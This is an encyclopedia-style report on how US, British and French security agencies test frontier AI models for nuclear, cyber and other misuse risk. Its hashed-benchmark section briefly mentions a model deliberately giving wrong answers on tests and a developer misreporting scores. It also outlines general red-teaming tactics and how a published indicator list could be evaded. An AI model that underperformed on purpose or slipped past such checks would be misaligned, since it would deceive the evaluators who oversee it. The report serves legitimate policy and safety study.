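# Security agencies and cleared reviewers assessing AI misuse risk

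## What classified review of AI models is and why it exists

In a classified review, government staff or contractors use secret information to assess an AI model, and the results stay wholly or partly secret. The reviews cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and try to establish whether one could help somebody build a weapon or mount a serious cyberattack. National security bodies carry them out rather than safety regulators. The United States has the most developed arrangements, which changed sharply in 2026.

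Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, wants to know whether Claude would give real help to someone designing a bomb. Its staff can ask Claude the questions but cannot judge the answers, because the facts that separate a working design from a plausible one are secret and the staff are not allowed to know them. Anthropic has called the risk hard to evaluate for "a private company acting alone". Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile, has tested Claude models for this risk. The NNSA can judge the answers, but it cannot share its results freely. When Axios first reported the tests, in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic did not disclose what the testers had found.

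A presidential memorandum made the arrangement general policy in October 2024, giving the NNSA the lead in testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk for the whole government, as the Department of Energy announced in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024).

### What the testers look for

Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Harm from the model's own errors or aims is a different subject. (A model that gets a drug dose wrong is dangerous, but nobody has misused it.)

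Uplift, the quantity that matters for misuse, is how much a model improves a person's chance of causing a harm compared with what they could do without it. In an invented example, a small group working from libraries and the internet has a 1 per cent chance of producing a usable weapon, and a 1.1 per cent chance if it also uses the model. The uplift is a tenth of a percentage point, however much correct physics the model produces. Nobody can measure this directly for a bomb, so testers have to infer uplift from the model's answers, which requires someone who knows which facts a real builder would be missing.

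The usual method is red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it do what it should not. A red team poses as the bad actor, rephrases questions the model has refused, and splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. The team's skill matters because a poor answer can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and the reliability of a "no uplift" finding depends on how well it was done.

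### Clearances and levels of secrecy

A cleared reviewer is a person whom a government has vetted and authorised to see classified information. A US security clearance makes someone eligible for access but does not grant it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). The holder must also have a "need to know" the particular information. Department of Energy clearances also vary by type of information, and nobody gets access solely because of their office or position, according to Sandia National Laboratories' guide *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*. So an AI company cannot get access to classified weapons data just by having a few employees vetted. An agency would also have to agree that those employees need the data.

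The US classifies information at three levels, based on how much its disclosure could damage national security. Under Executive Order 13526, Top Secret covers information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage." Secret covers information that could cause serious damage, and Confidential covers information that could cause lesser damage.

Most official secrets are secret because an official decided they should be. The historian Alex Wellerstein described how this system works in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* (2022). Presidential orders set out the categories, agency rules specify safeguards such as safes and couriers, and statutes, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917, punish breaches. Under Executive Order 13526, an official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy is supposed to leave the information unclassified.

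### Why nuclear weapons information is different

Congress created a separate legal system for nuclear secrets in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and overhauled it in 1954. Its central category is Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' part on *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines this as "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using it to make energy. The definition excludes data the government has declassified.

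Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists because of its content, whoever produces it, so the doctrine is commonly called "born secret". Officials have to recognise Restricted Data, but they don't create it by classifying it. Wellerstein traces this odd doctrine to a dispute after the war. Scientists from the Manhattan Project argued that there was no secret to keep, since any well-funded laboratory could discover the same physics. The military wanted control over the information itself. Congress settled the dispute by making secrecy as wide as possible at the start and giving the new Atomic Energy Commission the power only to narrow it.

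In practice the category is narrower than "all data" suggests. The regulation presumes that basic science is open, so a model that explains fission to a student is well outside the category. It also presumes that most civilian reactor technology and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are open. It presumes secrecy for detailed designs of nuclear explosives, the critical steps in making nuclear material, and properties of materials that matter mainly inside a nuclear explosion.

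### When a model produces the secret

The law is unsettled on what happens when a model writes down Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* makes the fullest argument that the Act applies, and it relies on a 1979 case. Howard Morland, a writer with no access to classified documents, had pieced together an article for *The Progressive* on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop publication. It conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that the article was dangerous because it set out concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction. Zhang and Henderson see a close parallel with language models, which also assemble their answers from public material, and they think the chance of liability is high. They add that a developer who has publicly warned of nuclear risks from its models may find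 it harder to deny having had "reason to believe" that the output could injure the United States, which is part of the Act's test.

The precedent is weaker than it sounds. Zhang and Henderson note that the ruling binds no other court. According to Wellerstein, the appeals judges were leaning towards the view that the born-secret rule might be unconstitutional when the government found a reason to declare the case moot. The constitutional obstacle is free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably covers text people create with language models, and point out that a direct government ban on publishing research survives in court only where the threat is direct, immediate and irreparable.

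The regulation also fits the slogan poorly. New information that meets the definition is provisionally treated as Restricted Data until the department's Director of Classification decides. But if a private party generates the information outside a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may make the ruling. They must do so in writing, and the department must then publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, which may omit all details. Claude's answer to an ordinary customer looks like privately generated information, so on this reading it would be presumed secret, but not finally classified until one of those two officials ruled. The provisions do not mention AI, and an official might well hesitate to make the ruling, since even a notice without details could reveal that there was something to find.

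A developer's liability is therefore far from certain, but the risk of it may still influence what companies do. Wellerstein observes that the government has used the born-secret rule to encourage voluntary compliance from journalists, academics and industry, and has generally avoided testing it in court. A company that does not want to become the test case has good reason to let the NNSA question its models on the NNSA's terms.

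The legal position may also depend on how a company releases its model. With a closed model, users send questions to the developer's servers, and the developer can filter the answers. Zhang and Henderson suggest that only the outputs might then be Restricted Data. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers that store what the model learned in training) and easily remove any filters. If users could retrieve nuclear secrets from the weights, the weights themselves might be born secret, and no one could recall them after release.

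Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a filter to stop it from revealing them is pointless. Her argument has some force for measured quantities that exist only in classified records, which a model is unlikely to guess reliably, but less for concepts. Morland had no access to secret data either, and in 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, after which the government classified his work. Someone without access to classified information cannot judge well how much of the danger lies in the unpublished numbers and how much in assembling public information.

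Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a person with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the accuracy or classified status of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, because a comment can do more damage than the publication did. If someone posted a chatbot's nuclear bomb design online, the physicists best able to judge it could not say publicly whether it was accurate.

Information about hacking falls under the ordinary classification system, in which an official must decide to classify it, so a software flaw that a company's model discovers is not born secret. A developer can lawfully test its own model's hacking skills and publish the scores. But it lacks the government's knowledge of threats and targets. It also lacks the benchmark that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence and for protecting national security computer systems, now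 uses to judge such skills.

### Safety cases

Developers and regulators need a way to decide from test results whether a system should be released. One way is to use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

- Claim: offering this model to the public through the company's website does not meaningfully raise anyone's chance of building a nuclear weapon.
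- Argument: the model gives no significant uplift over public sources, and a filter blocks the conversations where it might.
- Evidence: experts' red-team results for the model, and measured error rates for the filter.

A claim that an AI model is safe applies to a particular setting. If the claim depends on a filter, it fails once the model's weights can be downloaded, because users can then run the model without the filter. A critic can see that without a security clearance. But if the experts who tested the model work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and their results are classified, the public evidence is reduced to something like "a government agency tested the model and raised no objection", and readers have to decide how much to rely on it.

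### How a security agency differs from a regulator

Mark and Scher base their proposal for licensing AI on the Federal Aviation Administration, the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Each agency requires a company to show that its product is safe before selling or operating it. A reactor builder, for example, needs permission both to build the reactor and to run it. Mark and Scher would require AI developers to make a safety case before development begins. Such regulators exist to protect the public from unsafe products. They write for the applicant, the public and the courts that may review their decisions, and they normally publish their rules and reasons, except for trade secrets.

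A security agency protects the state against adversaries, partly by keeping what the state knows from them. It writes for cleared officials, and its work stays secret unless there is a justification for publishing it. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), follows this pattern. The Director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" by a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order makes no provision for a public report of them. It disclaims any mandatory licensing and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A drug company that loses before its regulator can read the reasons and appeal, but this order gives a developer that objects to its NSA designation no right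 to do either.

The contrast is imperfect. Officials are not allowed to classify Restricted Data to hide errors, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, but outsiders will struggle to tell when they have. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, is neither a licensing regulator nor a security agency. Some government measures are also compulsory. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

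### Timeline

- April 2024: the NNSA begins red teaming Anthropic's Claude models.
- November 2024: the US government sets up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce (TRAINS), through which its agencies test models jointly.
- June 2025: the Commerce Department renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- May 2026: CAISI enters into new testing agreements with AI developers.
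- June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which orders a classified threshold for cyber capabilities and a voluntary scheme for government access before release.
- December 2026: developers still take part in the order's scheme by choice, the NSA's threshold is secret, and the legal status of a model's nuclear outputs remains unsettled.

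## How models reach cleared testers

Government testers get access to a closed model when its developer agrees. Open-weight models need no such consent, and CAISI has examined the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. For a closed model, the developer signs an agreement, prepares a version of the model and gives the testers access to it. The testers question it, and somebody then tells the developer what they found. A failure at any of these steps makes the verdict less useful, and outsiders can check only some of the steps.

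### The agreement

CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, when the office was still called the AI Safety Institute. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quoted a spokesperson describing the agreements as "ongoing."

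On 5 May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency and CAISI's parent body, announced three more CAISI agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the developer of the Grok models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST did not say how many of these evaluations were classified.

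The agreements are voluntary and let the government test models before and after release. CAISI has no power to stop a release. If its testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer decides what to do. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summarized the policy in May 2025 as "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The industry likes this arrangement. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right home for the work and stressed its "voluntary basis".

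Citing unnamed sources, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Developers may therefore feel less free than the agreements suggest.

### The version handed over

Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. The public version of a model will refuse most questions about weapons, and those refusals reveal little about what the model knows. Testers want to know what it can do without safeguards because users sometimes find ways around them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on outside testing of AI systems, that evaluators need a "helpful-only" version to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. Comparing that version with the public one also lets evaluators measure how much the safeguards achieve.

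A developer has reasons to hesitate before sharing a model without its safeguards, since that version is probably the most dangerous product it owns and a leak would harm both the public and the developer's reputation. NIST said only that testers "frequently" receive such versions, so in some evaluations they may have had only the guarded model. A reassuring result from one of those evaluations would mainly be evidence about the safeguards.

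Testers also need to know that the model they examined is the one customers will get. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer could submit one version for testing and sell another, because the version that does best commercially may not do best in an audit. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifying number, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. Even an honest developer can cause a mismatch, because companies keep adjusting models up to the day of release and afterwards.

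### The place and the people

A classified environment is a building and a computer network that the government has approved for secret material. Testers need one if they type secret facts into their questions. They may need one even if their questions are innocuous, because a model's answer could contain Restricted Data. Nextgov/FCW reported that the companies' models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing, which permits classified tests but does not guarantee one for every model.

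The people come from several agencies. CAISI brings them together through TRAINS, the joint taskforce that it has chaired since the taskforce began on 20 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists these members at launch, besides the institute itself:

- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
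- ten national laboratories and their parent, the Department of Energy
- Homeland Security, with its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

By May 2026 the taskforce included people from more than 10 agencies, though NIST did not name the newcomers. Its stated tasks are to develop new methods and benchmarks for evaluating AI, assess national security risks jointly and run joint red-teaming exercises. The subjects include nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

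Some of the members are not weapons specialists. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten, sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI, according to PNNL (2024). Their inclusion makes sense because judging whether a model would help a novice requires some understanding of novices. But membership in the taskforce does not give access to every agency's files. The "need to know" rule still applies, so a cyber specialist in TRAINS has no automatic right to see the nuclear specialists' questions, and the civilian office that chairs the taskforce may not see all the evidence behind a member's conclusion.

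### Feedback to the developer

NIST described the agreements as a way of sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements". Evaluators from across the government regularly report through TRAINS, and CAISI is the industry's main point of contact. A finding from a classified test therefore has to pass from the agency that made it, through CAISI, to a company where few people are likely to hold the right clearance.

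Much of what the testers learn can be lost before it reaches the company's engineers. Suppose a model gives the correct value for a secret property of a metal. The testers cannot tell an uncleared engineer which answer was right, since that would confirm the secret. They might say only that the company should block questions about a broad subject. Without knowing the reason, the engineer cannot easily tell whether the block covers the real danger or whether it also covers a lot of harmless metallurgy.

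### Who tests for which risk

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) divided testing by type of risk and by whether the test was classified. The AI Safety Institute got the unclassified tests for every risk except nuclear. Security agencies got the classified tests and had to send their results to the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The institute would then pass any serious finding to the developer.

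The instructions on nuclear risk were the most detailed. Biden gave the Department of Energy, acting mainly through the NNSA, 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid tests, both classified and unclassified, using Restricted Data and secret information about threats. The NNSA was to write automated evaluations, build an interface for human red teams and prepare the technical and legal means of moving companies' models into its facilities. It had to finish an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. It also had to test the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after further training that might improve its performance, which is a form of elicitation. Each year the department would report to the President on every model it had tested, recommend any corrective action and assess whether its methods were good enough.

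For cyber risk, the NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how much a model could speed up offensive operations. Testing for chemical and biological risks was to start more slowly, with several departments writing a plan for classified tests and the Department of Energy setting up a pilot project with suitable facilities. Biden asked for safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. If a government secretly studies how a novice might make a pathogen, even to test a chatbot, other countries can suspect it of breaking the treaty that bans biological weapons.

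These instructions are no longer in force. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum mostly concerns the government's own use of AI. Its public text names no one to lead nuclear, chemical or biological testing of commercial models, but Trump also ordered a classified annex, due within 90 days, that may do so.

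Parts of the old division remain, though on a different basis. CAISI's current mandate still gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST's page for the office under its newest name.

| Risk | Assignment in October 2024 | Public position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Institute for unclassified tests, NSA for classified ones | CAISI leads unclassified tests; the NSA's classified role rests on Executive Order 14409 |
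| Nuclear and radiological | NNSA, for both kinds of test | No lead named in the replacement memorandum; the NNSA keeps its legal authority over nuclear secrets |
| Chemical and biological | Institute for unclassified tests; several departments to plan classified ones | CAISI leads unclassified tests; no lead named for classified ones |
| Harmful autonomous behaviour by a model | Institute, unclassified | Absent from the examples in CAISI's mandate |

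The gap on nuclear risk probably matters less than it seems. The rules on Restricted Data come from the Atomic Energy Act, which a presidential memorandum cannot repeal, and Trump's text leaves each agency's statutory powers unchanged. Any company that wants an expert judgement on bomb design still has to go to the same people. But the public documents no longer impose the 30-day deadline or the yearly report to the President.

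The NSA has meanwhile become more prominent. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, described the agency as taking a key role in the voluntary testing programme.

### Changes of leadership and name at CAISI

An arrangement that depends on companies' goodwill benefits from stable leadership, which CAISI has lacked. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, left the director's post in spring 2026 after four days, and Axios reported that he was pushed out. His successor, Chris Fall, who had worked at the Department of Energy and in the White House science office, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure (SC Media, *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*), which Bennet (2026) reported on 21 July in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

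In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. An unnamed White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the office about six months earlier. Under the plan, the testing office would remain civilian but be closer to the President's staff and further from NIST's scientists.

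The office also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The likely cause is an executive order from the end of September 2026 that renamed AI "super intelligence" across the government. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) described the order's effects on one agency. NIST had retitled its AI page *Super intelligence* by 30 September. Reuters was using the name CAISSI by 12 October, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called the office "recently renamed" on 28 October. So the name changed around the start of October, and nothing suggests that the office's job changed with it.

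### What each side needs to hide

Even when both sides are willing and have an agreement in place, the developer does not want to hand over the model's weights, which are expensive to train and which a thief could copy in an afternoon. The government does not want to hand over its questions. To run the test, either the government has to send its questions to the developer's servers or the developer has to send the model to the government.

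Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. The model's owner, M, wants to keep a set of information, P_M, private. The evaluator, E, needs a set of the owner's information, R_E, to do its job. If the two sets overlap (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty), there is a privacy problem. The evaluator likewise has private information, P_E, and the owner needs a set of the evaluator's information, R_M. The problem is mutual when neither P_M ∩ R_E nor P_E ∩ R_M is empty.

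The definition is useful because "information" covers more than weights and questions. Developers may want to hide a model's architecture, its training data and methods, and how its safeguards work, since knowing this would help people defeat them. Evaluators may want to see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or its internal workings, because these allow stronger tests. They may also want to hide their scoring methods, because a developer that knew exactly what counted as a dangerous answer could train the model to avoid that answer and little else.

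Government testers have two reasons to hide questions. The first is that models that have seen a test during training do better on it, which makes the score meaningless. This happens often. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence of leaked benchmarks in roughly half of 31 models that earlier researchers examined. An executive at Scale AI, CAISI's partner, told FedScoop that the company withheld the data for DualChem for this reason. DualChem is a set of 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. The second reason applies even if no model ever trains on the questions. A reader could learn from the NNSA's questions about bomb design which problems the agency thinks are hard.

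Contracts often include a promise by the developer not to record the questions. That may be enough for ordinary exam questions, but not for Restricted Data, which an agency is not allowed to send to an unapproved server even with such a promise.

### A copy in a government cloud

The most direct solution is to install a copy of the model in a classified data centre. Some commercial cloud companies run these for US agencies at the Top Secret level, cut off from the public internet and staffed by people with clearances. Anthropic installed Claude in one for the NNSA. With this arrangement, testers can type in whatever they are cleared to know.

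Running the model on the classified network protects the questions and answers very well, because neither needs to leave it. It also suits red teaming, in which a tester chooses each question after reading the last answer. The developer bears most of the risk, because its weights sit on machines it does not control, protected by the cloud company, the government's security and a contract. Theft by an outsider is probably less likely there than on most corporate networks. A developer may worry more that a copy lent for testing will be put to other uses, since in the 2026 memorandum the White House also told agencies to set up exchanges of AI models across their secure networks. The contract has to settle whether agencies may use the copy for anything besides testing.

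The developer also can't watch the tests when the model runs in the government's cloud, so it learns only what the testers tell it. On its own servers, it could see that a tester was asking clumsy questions or that a faulty setting was making the model seem less capable than it is. Unless the developer keeps sending updates, the testers may also spend months examining a model that the public has stopped using.

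### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt the memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops.

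Both parties also need to know what software is running inside the enclave, because a program there could send the questions out despite the encryption. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes its hash, a short string that is always the same for identical software and different if anything has changed. The chip signs the hashes and sends them to both parties. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical file, either party can compile it, compute the hash and compare it with the chip's. The parties send their secrets to the enclave only if the hashes match.

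The developer also has to supply code to run the model, and that code may itself be a trade secret, so the tester may have to approve a program without being allowed to read all of it. Trask and colleagues argue that even secret code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that reveal no secrets. The developer redacts the sensitive parts, and the enclave checks that the hidden code uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The tester can hide parts of the scoring code in the same way. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, delivers the results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

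Two sets of trials have put this into practice. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and UK AISI. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, the partners replaced the secret model and test questions with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. With everyone on a call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computation and file transfers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reviewing and approving. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a company would not accept for a real product. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not protect anyone's actual confidential assets.

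In the 2026 trials, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, tested it with unused prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks and other subjects. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private prompts. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the testers could not see the weights.

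These are real achievements, but Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps. Google could not rewrite all its code using open components, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the list. Outsiders could not fully reproduce one layer of the software. The trial also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report on what was running. The usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to conspire to break it, and that they have little reason to. That argument is weaker here because Google was both the cloud company and the company whose model was under test.

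The enclave's signed report shows what software ran, but not whether the weights inside are the ones customers use. To know that, a tester needs another check, such as comparing the model's answers with those of the public service.

The method is promising but unproven for cleared testers. Flash Lite is a small model that ran on a single graphics processor. The largest models need many processors, and the timing of messages between them may leak information. Red teaming would be cumbersome if both sides had to approve each new line of attack. The trials also used no classified questions. Encryption does not declassify anything, so an agency would have to approve an enclave for classified data before loading Restricted Data into it. The best use may be inside a Top Secret cloud, where the enclave could hide the weights from the government while the cloud protected the questions. CAISI has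 shown interest by signing a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 on testing models when the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) gives national security as one possible reason for that confidentiality.

### Benchmarks with hashed answers

In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed a cheaper method that needs no special hardware. The government, or anyone else, publishes the questions along with a hash of each correct answer. Nobody can feasibly work out an answer from its hash. A developer puts the questions to its own model, hashes the replies and counts how many match. Websites check passwords in much the same way, without storing the passwords themselves.

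Bricman's procedure hides the answers even from the organiser. Several experts write questions and hash their answers. The organiser sends each expert the other experts' questions, collects the hashed replies and keeps only the questions on which enough experts agree. Identical answers give identical hashes, so the organiser can check agreement by comparing only the hashes.

The weights stay with the developer, and the developer never sees an answer that its model could not produce. But the questions are public, and each must have one short, exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because a different spelling gives a different hash. This format rules out most of what a weapons expert would want to ask, including whether a model can find the fault in a plan.

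Short answers are also easy to guess. Anyone can hash a list of candidates and look for a match, so Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash function and suggests settings at which one core of an ordinary processor makes about one attempt a minute. At that speed, one core would take about a week to try a list of 10,000 chemical names. A thousand cores, which a foreign intelligence service could easily obtain, would take ten minutes. An attacker could find the match even sooner by asking a language model to put the most likely answers first. Bricman accepts this, and aims only to make the attack hard enough that people look elsewhere.

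Hashing is probably unsuitable for nuclear secrets because the answers are too easy to guess. Anybody with a computer could use a public list of hashed answers to confirm a correct guess, and the rules forbid cleared people to confirm such guesses. Hashing also can't prevent the developer, who runs the test alone, from misreporting the score, or the model from giving wrong answers to questions it can answer. The method is better suited to less sensitive subjects, as a cheap first check for developers who will never have access to a classified network.

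### Britain and France

Britain gave the work to UK AISI, a civilian body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Ministers announced at the time that it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Like CAISI, it relies on companies' consent, and its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

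UK AISI runs many of its own tests of dangerous capabilities and publishes some of the results quickly. When Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, UK AISI was the only non-American body to get access for a safety assessment, according to *Britain sets AI safety standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA. Within a week it published a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. Power companies could read this warning because it was public, though a secret review might have drawn on better knowledge of the infrastructure.

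A civilian tester that handles such models has to protect them and its own test questions without moving into an intelligence agency's building. On 1 October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an update on recent security changes to its frontier evaluations and the remaining work.

France announced INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025. A security body, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, steers it together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. The secretariat reports to the Prime Minister and oversees both the protection of French defence secrets and the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. INESIA's other members are civilian: the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms.

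On paper, INESIA's structure makes it easier to use secret knowledge in a test, because the body that guards the secrets also helps set the programme. It gives the civilian scientists less say over what to test and publish than their British counterparts have. How much less is hard to judge from the structure alone, because the government created INESIA without a separate legal identity. It coordinates existing bodies, which keep their own staff, laboratories and secrecy practices.

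## The nuclear weapons agency's tests and the conversation filter they produced

The NNSA's work with Anthropic is the clearest public example of what a developer can gain from a classified test. For about a year, agency staff questioned Claude in a Top Secret environment. They then gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a nuclear weapon. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning, and by August 2025 was running it on some customers' conversations. Most of what the public knows about the project comes from Anthropic, which has published the classifier's scores but not the agency's findings about Claude.

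### A year of red teaming

Anthropic has given two starting dates for the partnership. In its August 2025 account of the classifier, it gave the date as April 2024. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report that accompanied that model in February 2026, it dated the formal start to February 2024. The two sides may have signed an agreement in February and begun testing in April, since Axios also dated the red teaming from April.

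The first model tested was Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic told Axios it believed nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before. It relied on its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use. Sonnet was the middle of the three sizes in the Claude 3 family, so the first tests may have understated what the company's best model could do. The testers later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. The pilot was due to run until February 2025.

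The NNSA wanted to know whether people could misuse the models to develop weapons. Wendin Smith, then the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the government had to test AI's ability to produce "outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". Whether a model can produce such outputs is a narrower question than whether it provides uplift. A weapons scientist can judge whether an answer is correct and sensitive, but needs a further argument to show that it would bring a real group closer to a bomb.

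Anthropic depends on the NNSA for this judgement because it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. The agency gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. In 2024 Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests, but it has little to share if it receives only metrics and guidance.

In 2024, OpenAI assessed its o1 model with its own nuclear and radiological tests, which used no classified information or Restricted Data. It concluded that o1 with its safeguards could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. But it said it could not fully assess certain steps in making a weapon, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy.

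### A list that engineers could read

After the year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of what the company calls nuclear risk indicators, meant to distinguish conversations about developing a weapon from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company's team. The list is controlled but not classified, which means the agency restricts who may have it but readers do not need a security clearance.

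A classified list would have been nearly useless for this purpose, since few of Anthropic's engineers could have read it. The classifier might have been classified too, because someone could reconstruct the list by studying enough of its decisions. In that case, Anthropic could not have run it on the commercial servers that handle customers' conversations, or offered the method to other companies.

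Anyone planning to misuse Claude could have used a published list to phrase questions that avoided the indicators. A foreign weapons programme could also have learned from it which subjects American specialists find most telling.

An unclassified list of indicators can draw on secret knowledge because each indicator only has to describe a question, not answer it. For example, a hypothetical entry might describe users who ask for the exact dimensions of a weapon component, so that engineers can flag them. The entry would not contain the dimensions, and it is already obvious that a bomb-maker would want them.

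This works less well when even the existence of a question is secret, as it might be for an obscure material property that matters a great deal inside a weapon. The agency would have to omit such an entry or hide it in a much broader category. The list is therefore likely to be weakest on the subjects where the NNSA's knowledge is most exclusive, and nobody outside the agency can tell how large the gap is.

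### How Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier

Anthropic has not described how the classifier works beyond comparing it to an email spam filter. Such classifiers usually score each conversation and flag those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous conversations but also flags more harmless ones.

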